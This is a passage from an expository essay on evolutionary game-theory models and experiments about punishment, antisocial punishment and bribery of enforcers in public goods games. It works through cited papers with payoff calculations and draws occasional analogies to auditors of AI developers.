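The models above mix players at random. In spatial models, players sit on a grid, play with their nearest neighbours and copy them. Contributors can survive there in clusters, where they share the pot mostly with each other. On a square grid with groups of five and no punishment, they survive if $r$ is above 3.74 and drive out defectors completely above 5.49, whereas in a well-mixed population they need $r$ above 5 to survive.

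Clustering can help peer punishers as well. Punishers and plain cooperators often form separate areas, each bordering the defectors. A plain cooperator next to a punisher still earns more than the punisher, but the punishers may hold their border better and gradually take more of the grid. Szolnoki and Perc ran such a model with $r = 3.8$ in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017). A punisher paid at most 0.4 in each group, even when surrounded by targets. Punishers replaced plain cooperators when the largest possible fine exceeded 0.229, and eliminated defectors when it exceeded 0.361. Nobody fined the plain cooperators, and at both thresholds each fine cost the punisher more than it took from the defector.

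Punishers who pay into a common fund don't get this advantage so easily. In Perc's model the fund collects fees from all punishers and fines all offenders wherever they are, so a punisher gains nothing over a plain cooperator by having punishers as neighbours. Punishers can survive only if the fine on plain cooperators is larger than the fee. With a fee of 1 and plain cooperators paying half the defectors' fine, the defectors' fine has to exceed 2. At 1.99 plain cooperators eliminated the punishers, and at 2.01 punishers eliminated the plain cooperators. The two runs looked almost the same for the first hundred steps.

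Perc also checked whether the fund stayed solvent, meaning that its fees covered the cost of imposing all the fines. Under favourable conditions it did, even with up to half the population defecting. But it was never solvent while even a few cooperators who didn't pay into it survived. So when players interact locally, punishment no longer needs an option to leave, but non-funders must still be fined.

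Other spatial results are less encouraging. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) reports that strong pool punishment on a network stops defectors from taking over completely, but that defectors, plain cooperators and punishers keep replacing one another in an endless cycle. In Salahshour's model, punishment usually had to be more effective to spread on a grid than in a well-mixed population.

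Chen and colleagues instead changed who has to punish. In their game, each group randomly picks some of its contributors in every round to share the cost of fining that round's defectors, so no one is a punisher by type. Each unit of fine costs the punishers one unit in total.

In a group of five players with $r = 3$, one defector and a fine of 1.5, the defector receives 2.4 from the pot and ends with 0.9. The four contributors would earn 1.4 each without punishment, and together they pay 1.5 for the fine. If they are picked equally often, they average about 1.03 over many rounds, which is more than the defector. With two defectors, the pot is smaller and three contributors have to pay for two fines, so they average −0.2 while the defectors earn 0.3. In this game, contributors can earn more than the defectors in their group only if they outnumber them.

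A large well-mixed population also ends up with either full cooperation or full defection. It reaches full cooperation only if the fine and the chance of punishing are large enough and, for any $r$ below the group size, well over half of the players cooperate at the start. On a grid, moderate punishment worked best. With $r = 4$ and a fine of 2, contributors eliminated defectors if half of them punished at a time, but lost if all of them did, because punishing lowered their payoffs too much at the borders. Taking turns worked as well as drawing lots, but defectors won if the same contributors always punished.

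This shows that contributors can bear the large losses from punishing if they share them, but not why anyone would accept their turn. Chen and colleagues allow nobody to refuse. In the example with one defector, a contributor who always dodged the duty would earn 1.4 instead of about 1.03, so the original second-order problem remains.

### When people punish contributors

Students in Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment sometimes punished people who had contributed more than average, which nearly all of the models above rule out. A much larger experiment found that such punishment was common in some places.

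Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu. Groups of four stayed together for ten periods with punishment and ten without. The contribution rules were the same as in Zurich, but each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Herrmann and colleagues called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

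Students in every city punished free-riders, with only modest differences in severity between cities. Antisocial punishment varied far more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, while in some other cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The table gives average contributions out of 20 for two cities with little antisocial punishment and the two with the most.

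| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. When students could punish, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. Contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90.

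Some of that correlation probably reflects differences between the students that existed before the experiment. Cities with more antisocial punishment also had lower contributions in the first period, before any punishment had taken place. But antisocial punishment could plausibly also reduce contributions. If contributing doesn't protect people from punishment, they have less reason to respond to a fine by contributing more, and low contributors did respond less in the cities with more antisocial punishment. Revenge seems to be one motive, since students in many of the cities punished contributors more after being punished themselves. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues see this as a reason why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state.

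Adding antisocial punishers weakens several of the solutions above. David Rand and Martin Nowak (2011) added them to a game that players could leave, and found that punishment might no longer increase cooperation and instead became a way for players of any type to protect themselves against competitors. García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every possible combination of contributing and punishing in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. Coordinated punishment could still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited how long it lasted.

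In Salahshour's pool model, contributors pay into a fund that fines defectors, and defectors pay into a fund that fines contributors. Each fund also spends part of its money on fining members of its own side who didn't pay into it. When the common project was productive enough and punishment effective enough, contributors who punish took over, even though everyone mixed at random and nobody could leave. When punishment was effective but the project brought in little, defectors who punish took over. Neither side's fund survived unless it fined both its opponents and its own non-payers. These results come from populations that began with equal numbers of every type. Plain defection is also stable in the well-mixed version for any $r$ below the group size, so a population that starts with only plain defectors can stay that way.

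But defectors who punish contributors face a second-order problem too. Punishing costs them money, so a defector who leaves it to others earns more. Szolnoki and Perc showed that this can rescue the contributors. They set $r$ at 3, too low for contributors to survive on the grid without help. When the only types were contributors who punish and defectors who punish, the contributors always died out. When Szolnoki and Perc added defectors who don't punish, these formed a thin layer around the clusters of punishing contributors. They displaced the punishing defectors on the layer's outer side, who were paying to fine the contributors nearby. The contributors on the inner side fined the non-punishing defectors and took their places. The layer moved outwards until no punishing defectors remained, and then the contributors eliminated the layer too.

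The rescue is fragile. It works only if punishing others takes a fairly large amount from the punisher's own payoff. If the loss is small, defectors can punish contributors with little harm to themselves and survive or win, but if it is too large, defectors also win. The effect disappears when everyone mixes at random, and it needs a very large population. In one run on a grid of 640,000 players, the contributors came close to extinction before they recovered, and in a small population they would probably have died out.

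The conditions in the table below assume that only contributors punish.

| Solution | What it needs | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A fund that also fines non-funders | A record of who has paid; expected fines on non-funders above the fee; many funders at the start, or freedom to stay out | A compulsory game that starts with mostly defectors |
| Freedom to stay out | An outside income above what defectors earn among themselves and below what a working group earns | No real exit; frequent random switching; for a fund, a very large population |
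| Withholding help | Mutual help worth more than the cost of contributing; records that everyone knows and agrees on | Poor information; an existing custom of helping people whether or not they contribute |
| Local interaction | Players who meet and copy mainly their neighbours; for a fund, a fine on non-funders above the fee | Fines that are too small; random mixing |
| Sharing the cost of punishing | Large enough fines; in a well-mixed population, a clear majority of contributors at the start | Contributors who refuse their turn |

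## What a bribe does to a punishing institution

The remedies so far all assume that punishers punish everyone they are supposed to. A bribe can undo that cheaply. Suppose cheating brings a gain of $g$, an honest enforcer fines cheats $f$, and a corrupt enforcer lets them off for a bribe of $T$. Zhou, Belloum and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamics of corruption under an optional external supervision service*, start from the case

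$$T < g < f.$$

Cheating is worthwhile under a corrupt enforcer, because the bribe is smaller than the gain, but not under an honest one, whose fine is larger than the gain. With the paper's figures of 0.2 for the bribe, 0.5 for the gain and 2 for the fine, a cheat ends up 0.3 better off with a corrupt enforcer and 1.5 worse off with an honest one.

A bribe between 0.5 and 2 would be large enough to deter cheating, much as a fine does. Anyone already caught would pay it, because the fine costs more, but anyone who expected to pay it wouldn't cheat.

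If a share $y$ of enforcers are honest and cheats can't tell which ones, cheating costs $yf + (1-y)T$ on average. It stops paying when

$$y > \frac{g-T}{f-T},$$

which is one-sixth with the figures above. Doubling the fine to 4 lowers the share to about 8%, so a large fine can make up for a shortage of honest enforcers. It can't make up for having none. Suppose skipping a safety test saves an AI developer \$2 million, the penalty is \$10 million, and a favour that costs the developer \$400,000 is certain to buy a clean report. Skipping the test then gains \$1.6 million, and would still gain \$1.6 million if the penalty were \$100 million.

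### Why a stronger institution can do worse

*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) adds bribery to the pool-punishment model of Sigmund and colleagues. Groups of five come from a population of 100, with $r = 3$ and a fee of 0.7. Players can join the game or stay out as "loners". The fund, here a central authority, fines every participant who hasn't paid the fee, including peer punishers. Each pool punisher in the group adds $B$ to that fine.

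The new players, called "corruptors", contribute nothing and pay the authority a bribe of 0.35 (half the fee) to escape its fine. The table shows what a fifth player earns in a group with four pool punishers.

| Fifth player | Weak central fine ($B = 0.7$) | Strong central fine ($B = 7$) |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Peer punisher | −0.8 | −26 |
| Defector | −0.4 | −25.6 |
| Corruptor | 2.05 | 2.05 |

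Corruptors earn the most, and a fine ten times larger does not reduce their earnings, but it does hurt peer punishers. In this model, only peer punishers punish corruptors, and nobody can bribe them, so a corruptor who meets four of them loses 2.8 in fines and ends with a payoff of −0.75.

Abdallah and colleagues calculated how often each strategy would dominate the population in the long run.

| Strategy | Weak central fines | Very strong central fines |
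|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% |
| Pool punishers | 1% | 35% |
| Plain cooperators | 1% | 3% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% |
| Defectors | 2% | 11% |
| Loners | 2% | 20% |

The combined share of the three strategies that contribute to the common good falls from 95% to 49%. In the supplement to the paper's preprint, Abdallah and colleagues (2013) calculate the value of $B$ at which this change happens. With one pool punisher among 99 peer punishers, each peer punisher shares a group with it 4 times in 99 and so loses $4B/99$ on average, while the pool punisher loses its fee of 0.7. Once $B$ exceeds about 17.3, the pool punisher does better and others copy it.

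After that, the institution has no other punishers to rely on. Corruptors displace the pool punishers because a lone corruptor earns 2.05, while pool punishers among themselves earn 1.3. But corruptors depend on other people's contributions. When everyone is a corruptor, nobody contributes and each loses 0.35, so defectors and loners do better and the population starts another cycle.

In one simulation, cooperation deteriorated at $B = 7$, well below the threshold, possibly because the formula covers only a single newcomer, while random switching sometimes produces several. At $B = 7$, three pool punishers at once would be enough to make peer punishers worse off.

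An extension of the model by Abdallah and colleagues suggests that central authorities need not be weak. They added "hybrid" punishers, who pay the central fee and also fine offenders themselves, so the authority has no reason to fine them. Hybrids dominated 96% of the time even with very strong central fines. A strong authority therefore did harm by fining independent punishers, and became much less dangerous once those punishers could work alongside it. Drift is still a problem, because hybrids and pool punishers earn the same when nobody offends, so pool punishers can slowly replace hybrids and let corruptors back in. Abdallah and colleagues suggest fining people who only pay the fee, and compare this to courts that fine citizens who avoid jury duty.

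They also suggest that the model helps explain why authoritarian states often provide few public goods, but this is an interpretation they didn't test on data from any state. The model's authority is also very simple. It accepts every bribe at a fixed price, and none of the players receives the money.

### An experiment with leaders who could take bribes

Muthukrishna (2018) argues in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* that bribery is a form of cooperation in which two people help each other at the expense of a larger group. In 2017, Muthukrishna, Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich reported an experiment on how bribery affects a group with a leader who can punish members. They recruited 274 people in Canada, with an average age of 21, who played in groups of four to seven.

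In every round, each player paid a fixed tax and had ten points left to divide. The computer randomly picked a leader, who could spend the tax money on punishing the other players. Unspent tax money disappeared, so leaders saved nothing by being lenient. Because the computer drew a new leader each round, nobody could build a reputation as leader.

The control game was an ordinary public goods game with such a leader. In the bribery game, players could also offer points to the leader. The instructions described these offers in neutral language. For each player, the leader then either took the offer, punished the player, or did nothing.

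The experimenters varied economic potential and leader strength between groups. Each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every member in groups with poor economic potential and 0.6 in groups with rich potential. Each tax point spent on punishment removed one point if the leader was weak and three if the leader was strong. The five versions of the game were the control, the bribery game, and the bribery game with each of three anti-corruption measures. Every group played four of the five in random order.

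Each point a player contributed was worth 0.3 or 0.6 points to the leader, but each point offered as a bribe was worth a full point. A leader who cared only about income would therefore punish people for failing to bribe, and a strong leader could do so more effectively. Muthukrishna and colleagues predicted that stronger leaders would raise contributions in the control game and lower them in the bribery game.

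Overall, contributions fell by 25%, or about 1.4 points per round, when bribery was possible. Strong leaders' odds of accepting a bribe were roughly twice those of weak leaders, and their odds of doing nothing were less than a third as high. Strong leaders barely raised contributions in the control game and clearly lowered them in the bribery game.

Self-interest doesn't explain all the behavior in the bribery game. Leaders also punished people for contributing little, and many players kept contributing. Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute this to norms that people brought to the game. Participants who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more likely to accept bribes, while those whose families came from such countries were less likely to. The two measures overlapped a good deal, and the effect of having lived in a corrupt country appeared only after the analysis separated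 them.

Extra power can backfire in both this experiment and the model of Abdallah and colleagues, but for different reasons. In the model, a powerful authority drives out the peer punishers who would have caught the corruptors. The experiment had no peer punishers, and strong leaders did damage by using their power to collect bribes.

The three anti-corruption measures gave mixed results. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader contributed to the pool. Under full transparency, they also saw everyone's contributions and bribes, without names, and what the leader did in each case. Under forced investment, the leader had to put all ten points into the pool. The table shows how contributions changed compared with the plain bribery game, in standard deviations of a little over three points each.

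| | Weak leader, poor | Strong leader, poor | Weak leader, rich | Strong leader, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial transparency | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Full transparency | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Forced investment | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| No bribery possible | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Full transparency recovered most of the loss where leaders were strong and returns were poor, and more than half of it in both settings with rich returns. Where leaders were weak and returns were poor, full transparency had no effect, partial transparency reduced contributions by about a third of a point, and forced investment reduced them by more. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that transparency in that setting showed players how little their leaders contributed, and weak leaders couldn't make anyone contribute more. Leaders who had to invest may have taken bribes to get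 their money back. The forced-investment result is hard to apply to larger groups because one compulsory contribution makes up much of the pool in a four-player game.

Full transparency also revealed more than most disclosure rules do. Publishing an auditor's report would resemble partial transparency at best, unless it also showed what the auditor had received from the company.

### Who gets the bribe, and who pays it

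In Abdallah and colleagues' model, the central authority absorbs the bribes. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) let the punishers keep them and found that corruption can then sustain cooperation.

Their punishers contribute 1 and pay a fee $G$, and nobody fines plain cooperators for not paying it. Defectors only sometimes offer a bribe, and punishers only sometimes accept. Let $\phi$ be the chance that a given defector and a given punisher make a deal. The deal costs the defector $h$ and is worth $T$ to the punisher. If there is no deal, the defector pays a fine of $B$. For a punisher and a plain cooperator who each face $n_D$ defectors, the payoffs differ by

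$$\Pi_P - \Pi_C = \phi T n_D - G.$$

Punishers can therefore do better than plain cooperators when there are enough defectors to pay them. The bribes solve the second-order free-riding problem by giving punishers an income from enforcement that plain cooperators don't get.

One example uses groups of five and $r = 3$. The fee and the fine are both 0.5, a bribe costs the defector 0.1 and is worth 0.8 to the punisher, and deals happen 80% of the time. The population settles at about 56% punishers, 25% plain cooperators and 19% defectors, so roughly four players in five contribute. Average earnings are about 1.5, out of a possible 2. When every defector bribes and every punisher accepts, plain cooperators disappear, but about 82% of the population still contributes because the punishers contribute too.

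The mixture of all three types is stable only if

$$\phi T > (1-\phi)B + \phi h.$$

The left side is what a punisher expects to get from each defector, and the right side is what a defector expects to lose to each punisher. This can hold only if $T > h$, meaning the taker gains more from the bribe than the giver loses. Cash bribes don't meet this condition, so the three types replace one another in cycles, or defectors take over. In the cycles, defectors attract punishers by paying bribes, punishers then reduce the number of defectors and lose their income, plain cooperators replace the punishers, and defectors return.

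Favours such as early access to a new AI model can pass the test, because they might burden the developer very little and be worth a great deal to an auditor. Even so, the stable outcome depends on a steady supply of defectors, which is a serious drawback if a single violation can do great harm.

The people who bribe also matter. Zhou and colleagues distinguish collusive bribes, which rule-breakers pay to escape punishment, from harassment bribes, which an official may demand from anyone. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, allow both cooperators and defectors to pay a leader. Cooperators offer a bribe with probability $p$ and defectors with probability $q$, and the leader accepts with probability $\gamma_b$. Bribery changes the advantage of cooperating over defecting by

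$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,\gamma_b T\,(q-p).$$

Corruption helps cooperation when defectors offer bribes more often than cooperators do, and hurts it when they offer them less often. Suppose the leader of a group of five accepts 60% of the bribes offered, and each bribe is 1. If 80% of defectors and 30% of cooperators offer one, cooperation gains 0.24.

This result depends on an odd assumption in Liu and Chen's formulas, that paying a bribe doesn't reduce the fine. Bribery is only an extra expense, so it harms whichever side pays it more often. That may describe officials who demand money and give nothing back, but it leaves out the lower fine that makes a collusive bribe attractive. The model's leaders also punish and accept bribes at fixed rates, whatever power they have, so the model can't reproduce the strong leaders in Muthukrishna's experiment who used their power to collect more. The model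 is therefore weak evidence against that experiment.

### Paying someone to watch the enforcer

Zhou and colleagues let the potential victims of corruption protect themselves. Players meet in pairs, and each pair has an enforcer. A cooperator can pay for an outside service that detects whether the other player has cheated and bribed the enforcer. If the service finds a bribe, the cheat pays the full fine, and the enforcer forfeits part of its income and refunds the cost of the service.

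The outside check can deter cheats even when every enforcer is corrupt. A cheat then always pays the bribe $T$, plus the fine $f$ if the other player has hired the service. Cheating is unprofitable when the share of players who hire the service exceeds $(g-T)/f$, or 15% with the figures at the start of this section.

But once cheating is rare, players who don't pay for the service do better than those who do, so players stop paying. Cheats then return, and players start hiring the service again. The same difficulty arises when clients can inspect their umpire. The mix of honest and corrupt enforcers can also drift, because both kinds earn the same when nobody cheats or offers a bribe.

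The outcome depends on how many enforcers are honest at the start. In a run that began with 10% honest enforcers, below the one-sixth needed, all the enforcers became corrupt and the players kept cycling. Lasting cooperation was more likely when more enforcers started out honest. It was also more likely when enforcers switched at random more often, which kept bringing honest ones back.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the cheapest supervision isn't always the best, partly because a corrupt enforcer who gets caught in their model has to refund the cost of the service. A cheaper service therefore means a smaller penalty. With a bribe of 0.2 and a service that costs 0.1, an enforcer caught in one deal earns 0.3, compared with 0.4 for an honest one. If the service is free, there is nothing to refund and both earn 0.4. A separate fine on corrupt enforcers would remove this problem.

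A more important assumption, stated in a footnote, is that there are infinitely many supervising organisations. The cheat doesn't know which one the cooperator has hired, so it can't bribe the supervisor. If there were only a few, a cheat could guess which one to approach, and supervisors could be corrupted just as enforcers can.

### Enforcers who break the rules themselves

Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán reached a conclusion that seems to contradict most of these results. In their "corruption game", some punishers who defected but were punished less than ordinary defectors could sustain cooperation among everyone else. They suggested that policymakers might "use corruption to the advantage of a society". Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, describe that result but challenge the advice. They mention a wasp species, *Dolichovespula sylvestris*,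 in which queens, and workers that themselves defect, seem to do most of the punishing.

In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's version, players meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator loses 1. Suppose punishment takes 5 from an ordinary defector but only 2.5 from a defecting punisher, and the punisher loses 0.2 each time it punishes. Leaving small payments aside, the population can settle at about 54% defecting punishers and 46% cooperators. Ordinary defectors can't spread because their punishment is too severe. This kind of corruption is stable whenever the penalty for ordinary defectors exceeds the penalty for defecting punishers plus what a punisher loses by punishing.

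The disagreement comes from whether a corrupt enforcer still punishes violations. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán's punishers break the rules themselves but still punish everyone else who does, whereas the authority in Abdallah and colleagues' model stops punishing anyone who pays it. An auditor that cheated on its own taxes but still reported every violation would keep developers under pressure, while one that sold clean reports would not. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki's model falls in between, because a bribe cancels the fine but still costs the defector something and rewards the punisher.

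Even where exempt punishers sustain cooperation, everyone in the example earns only about 0.4 on average, compared with 2 in a population of honest punishers. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin found that very small payments from plain cooperators to punishers could be enough to reach the better outcome. In their simulations the payment was 0.01 per encounter, far below the 0.2 cost of punishing someone. When nobody defects, the payment lets honest punishers earn slightly more than plain cooperators, so drift no longer reduces their numbers.

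Honest punishment is then stable if the penalties for ordinary defectors and for defecting punishers both exceed 2, which is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The penalties of 5 and 2.5 meet both this condition and the one for stable corruption, so the starting point determines which outcome the population reaches. When almost everyone started as a defecting punisher, up to 80% of simulations ended with honest punishment. The proportion was highest when both kinds of defector faced about the same penalty. A population of ordinary defectors remained stable throughout, so the payments couldn't create enforcement where there was none, though they could reform corrupt enforcers.

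## Why corruption returns when nobody checks the umpire

Umpires who live on fees can lose them by taking bribes, if their clients find out and leave. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models this threat. In the model, the threat makes umpires honest, but clients then stop checking them to save money, and corruption returns.

### A game with an umpire

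Two players meet, and each can give the other a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to itself. A randomly assigned umpire watches, and each player pays the umpire a fee $f$ before the game. An honest umpire fines every defector $A$, and neither the umpire nor the other player receives the money. A corrupt umpire takes a bribe $T$ from every defector and imposes no fine.

Before paying the fee, a player can spend $h$ to learn which kind of umpire it faces, and can leave if it dislikes the answer. If either player leaves, there is no game and the umpire earns nothing. There are four types of player:

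- *Trusting cooperators* don't check, and cooperate.
- *Checking cooperators* pay $h$ and leave if the umpire is corrupt.
- *Trusting defectors* don't check, and hope that the umpire takes bribes.
- *Checking defectors* pay $h$ and leave if the umpire is honest.

Lee and colleagues call the trusting types "optimistic" and the checking types "prudent". Their main example uses $b = 1$, $c = 0.5$, $f = T = 0.2$, $h = 0.1$ and $A = 2$. The table shows what each type earns against a trusting partner.

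| Player | Honest umpire, partner cooperates | Honest umpire, partner defects | Corrupt umpire, partner cooperates | Corrupt umpire, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting cooperator | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Checking cooperator | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Trusting defector | −1.2 | −2.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Checking defector | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Lee and colleagues assume four inequalities, all of which limit the cost of checking:

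$$f + h < b - c, \qquad c + h < A, \qquad T + h < c, \qquad h < \sqrt{f(f+T)}.$$

Under the first condition, mutual cooperation is still worthwhile after a player pays for both the umpire and the check. Under the second, an honest umpire's fine costs more than cooperating and checking combined. Under the third, checking and then bribing a corrupt umpire costs less than cooperating. The third condition sets the tightest limit in this example, about 0.28, and determines whether honest umpires can come back after corruption has taken over.

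### From honesty to corruption and back

Suppose every umpire is honest. Defecting saves 0.5 but brings a fine of 2, so players cooperate. Checking costs 0.1 and never finds a corrupt umpire, so cooperators who trust the umpire earn 0.3 and those who check earn 0.2. Players copy the higher earners, so checking disappears.

Nobody now offers bribes, so an umpire willing to take one behaves exactly like an honest umpire and earns the same 0.4 in fees. Corruptible umpires can therefore spread by drift without anyone noticing. Players who occasionally switch strategies at random also give corruptible umpires an advantage. The table shows what an umpire earns from a trusting cooperator paired with each type.

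| Other player | Honest umpire earns | Corrupt umpire earns |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting cooperator | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Checking cooperator | 0.4 | 0 |
| Trusting defector | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Checking defector | 0 | 0.6 |

If random switching produces the last three types equally often, corrupt umpires average 0.4 from these pairs and honest ones 0.27. The business that corrupt umpires lose to checking cooperators equals what honest umpires lose to checking defectors, so the bribes decide the matter. (The main text of the paper treats both kinds of umpire as earning the same from a trusting cooperator and a trusting defector, but its payoff formulas include the bribe, as the table does.)

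For a while, the corruption does no harm, because everyone still cooperates. But once fewer than a third of umpires are honest, checking defectors earn more than trusting cooperators. Below one-sixth, trusting defectors also earn more than trusting cooperators. The size of the fine affects how the breakdown starts. With a fine of 0.7 instead of 2, trusting defectors earn more than trusting cooperators once fewer than 60% of umpires are honest. Lee and colleagues found the same overall cycle with both fines.

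As defectors take over, almost all umpires become corrupt, and defectors no longer need to check them. When two trusting defectors meet, each pays a fee and a bribe and gets nothing in return, ending with −0.4. A cooperator who checks spends 0.1 to find out that the umpire is corrupt, then leaves. The cooperator loses less, so others copy it.

Defectors don't disappear completely, because a trusting defector loses nothing when its partner walks away. If trusting defectors make up a share $z$ of the population and checking cooperators the rest, a trusting defector earns $-(f+T)z$ on average and a checking cooperator earns $-h$. These are equal when

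$$z = \frac{h}{f+T} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 25\%.$$

The players therefore settle at 25% trusting defectors and 75% checking cooperators. Nobody actually cooperates at this point, because all the would-be cooperators leave.

Corrupt umpires now keep a pair of players only if both are trusting defectors, which happens in one meeting out of 16. Each such pair pays 0.8, so a corrupt umpire averages 0.05 per meeting, whereas an honest umpire would keep every pair and earn 0.4. Umpires therefore start to copy the honest ones. Honest umpires fine the defectors, so cooperators take over, and the cooperators soon find that they can save 0.1 by not checking the umpire.

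The last inequality comes from comparing the umpires' earnings. A corrupt umpire averages $2(f+T)z^2$ and an honest one $2f$. Substituting $z = h/(f+T)$ shows that an honest umpire earns more only if $h^2 < f(f+T)$. If checking costs 0.28, about 71% of players are trusting defectors, half of all pairs stay, and the two kinds of umpire earn the same. If checking costs more than that, honest umpires can't spread, and the population remains corrupt.

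### Why umpires need clients who leave

In this model nobody fines a corrupt umpire or dismisses it. Its only loss is the fees of clients who leave. Let $u$ be the share of players who are checking cooperators, $v$ the share who are checking defectors, and $d$ the share of defectors of both types. An honest umpire's average income exceeds a corrupt umpire's by

$$2f\left[(1-v)^2 - (1-u)^2\right] - 2Td(1-u).$$

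The part in square brackets is the difference between the chance that a pair stays with an honest umpire and the chance that it stays with a corrupt one. Pairs are more likely to stay with an honest umpire only if more cooperators than defectors check. If players had to accept whichever umpire they got, the whole expression would reduce to $-2Td$. Honest umpires would then never earn more than corrupt ones, and would earn less whenever anyone defected.

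The players who leave are the ones an honest umpire would protect from a cheating partner. An AI developer that wants a clean report may not have that reason to avoid a corrupt auditor.

Leaving also has to be selective. *Games of Corruption*, an earlier paper by Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, models illegal logging. Harvesters in the model can refuse to hire any enforcer at all, without first paying to find out which ones are honest. Once nearly everyone refuses, honest and corrupt enforcers both earn nothing, so honesty has no advantage. Populations settled into one of two outcomes instead of cycling. From 100 random starting points, 72 ended with legal logging and 28 with illegal logging and no enforcement. When harvesters received free information about enforcers, 95 ended with legal logging.

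Letting enforcers switch randomly between honest and corrupt removed the trap if they switched equally often in both directions. But if they turned corrupt six times as often as they turned honest, 86% of harvesters ended up logging illegally and refusing enforcement.

The 2019 model does not include players who opt out. At its lowest point everyone earns −0.1, so players would do better to opt out and earn 0. If many did, honest umpires would have few clients to win back, and the recovery might never start.

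### How often umpires are honest

Lee and colleagues calculated the long-run ratio of honest to corrupt umpires when new strategies appear very rarely. For $N$ umpires it is

$$(19N + 87) : 109.$$

The final column below comes from the same calculation and gives the share of time in which nobody cooperates.

| Number of umpires | Honest to corrupt | Umpires honest | No cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
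| 3 | 144 : 109, or 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 31% |
| 10 | 277 : 109, or 2.5 to 1 | 72% | 20% |
| 50 | 1,037 : 109, or 9.5 to 1 | 90% | 7% |

These are shares of time, not a stable mix of umpires. With three umpires, all are honest for about 57% of the time and all are corrupt for most of the rest.

The ratio improves with the number of umpires because corruption can spread only by chance while everyone trusts and cooperates. Honest and corrupt umpires earn the same at that stage, so corruption spreads from one umpire to all $N$ with probability $1/N$. A group of ten umpires therefore stays honest longer than a group of three.

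The formula holds only under narrow conditions. New strategies must be so rare that each one either takes over, settles into a stable mix or dies out before the next appears. Players and umpires must always copy whoever earns more, however small the difference. New strategies must enter both populations equally often. For ten umpires, the paper's more general formula gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1 if new strategies enter the umpire population ten times as often as the player population, and 7 to 1 if they enter it a tenth as often.

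Under these conditions, neither the number of players nor the exact values of $A$, $T$, $f$, $h$, $b$ and $c$ matter, as long as the four inequalities hold. A tenfold increase in the fine would therefore leave umpires corrupt just as often. In a simulation close to these conditions, with 50 players and ten umpires, the ratio was 2.15 to 1, compared with the predicted 2.54.

Even a large number of umpires does not ensure honesty. When players try new strategies more often, a few defectors are always around to pay bribes, so corruption no longer depends on luck to spread. Lee and colleagues found that corruption persisted even in the limit of infinitely many umpires. It came and went in cycles when there was little random switching, and as switching increased, the cycles shrank until corruption settled at a constant level. Weaker imitation and higher checking costs could also damp the cycles.

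At the other extreme, a single umpire has no others to copy, so the ratio formula doesn't apply. Lee and colleagues report similar cycles if that umpire always chooses whichever of honesty and corruption earns it more at the moment. With the values above, it would take bribes once a few trusting defectors offered them. Later, when only trusting defectors and checking cooperators were left, it would return to honesty as soon as checking cooperators passed about 29% of players, because more than half of all pairs would then leave a corrupt umpire.

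However, the umpire in this model is short-sighted and doesn't consider that taking bribes will drive away future clients. An umpire that planned ahead might refuse bribes to protect its fees, but the model can't show that.

### Who pays for the checking

Everyone who plays must pay the umpire's fee, but players can leave the checking to others. When umpires are honest, a trusting cooperator earns $h$ more than a checking one, whatever their partners do. With $h = 0.1$, the share of cooperators who check falls from 50% to 10% in about 22 units of time. As with pool punishment, this decline happens even if nobody defects.

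This is second-order free-riding again, because players who don't check benefit from those who do. Suppose 10% of players are trusting defectors and everyone else cooperates. Honest umpires earn as much as corrupt ones if only about 5% of all players are cooperators who check, and they earn more if that share is higher. Trusting cooperators then get honest umpires without paying to find them.

Checking an umpire benefits the player who does it, but only when many players already defect. A cooperator who leaves a corrupt umpire avoids a loss of 0.7 if its partner would have defected, but gives up a gain of 0.3 if the partner would have cooperated. Even if every umpire is corrupt and nobody else checks, paying 0.1 for the information is worthwhile only when more than 40% of players defect. Players therefore start checking long after the point when a little checking would have kept umpires honest.

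In a statement from Dieckmann's institute, IIASA (2019), the researchers conclude that successful anti-corruption measures "undermine their own success", and Dieckmann recommends keeping up costly vigilance even when corruption seems low. This is sound advice for a community, but no individual in the model gains by following it, so someone would have to make people pay for the checks, or an outside body would have to provide them.

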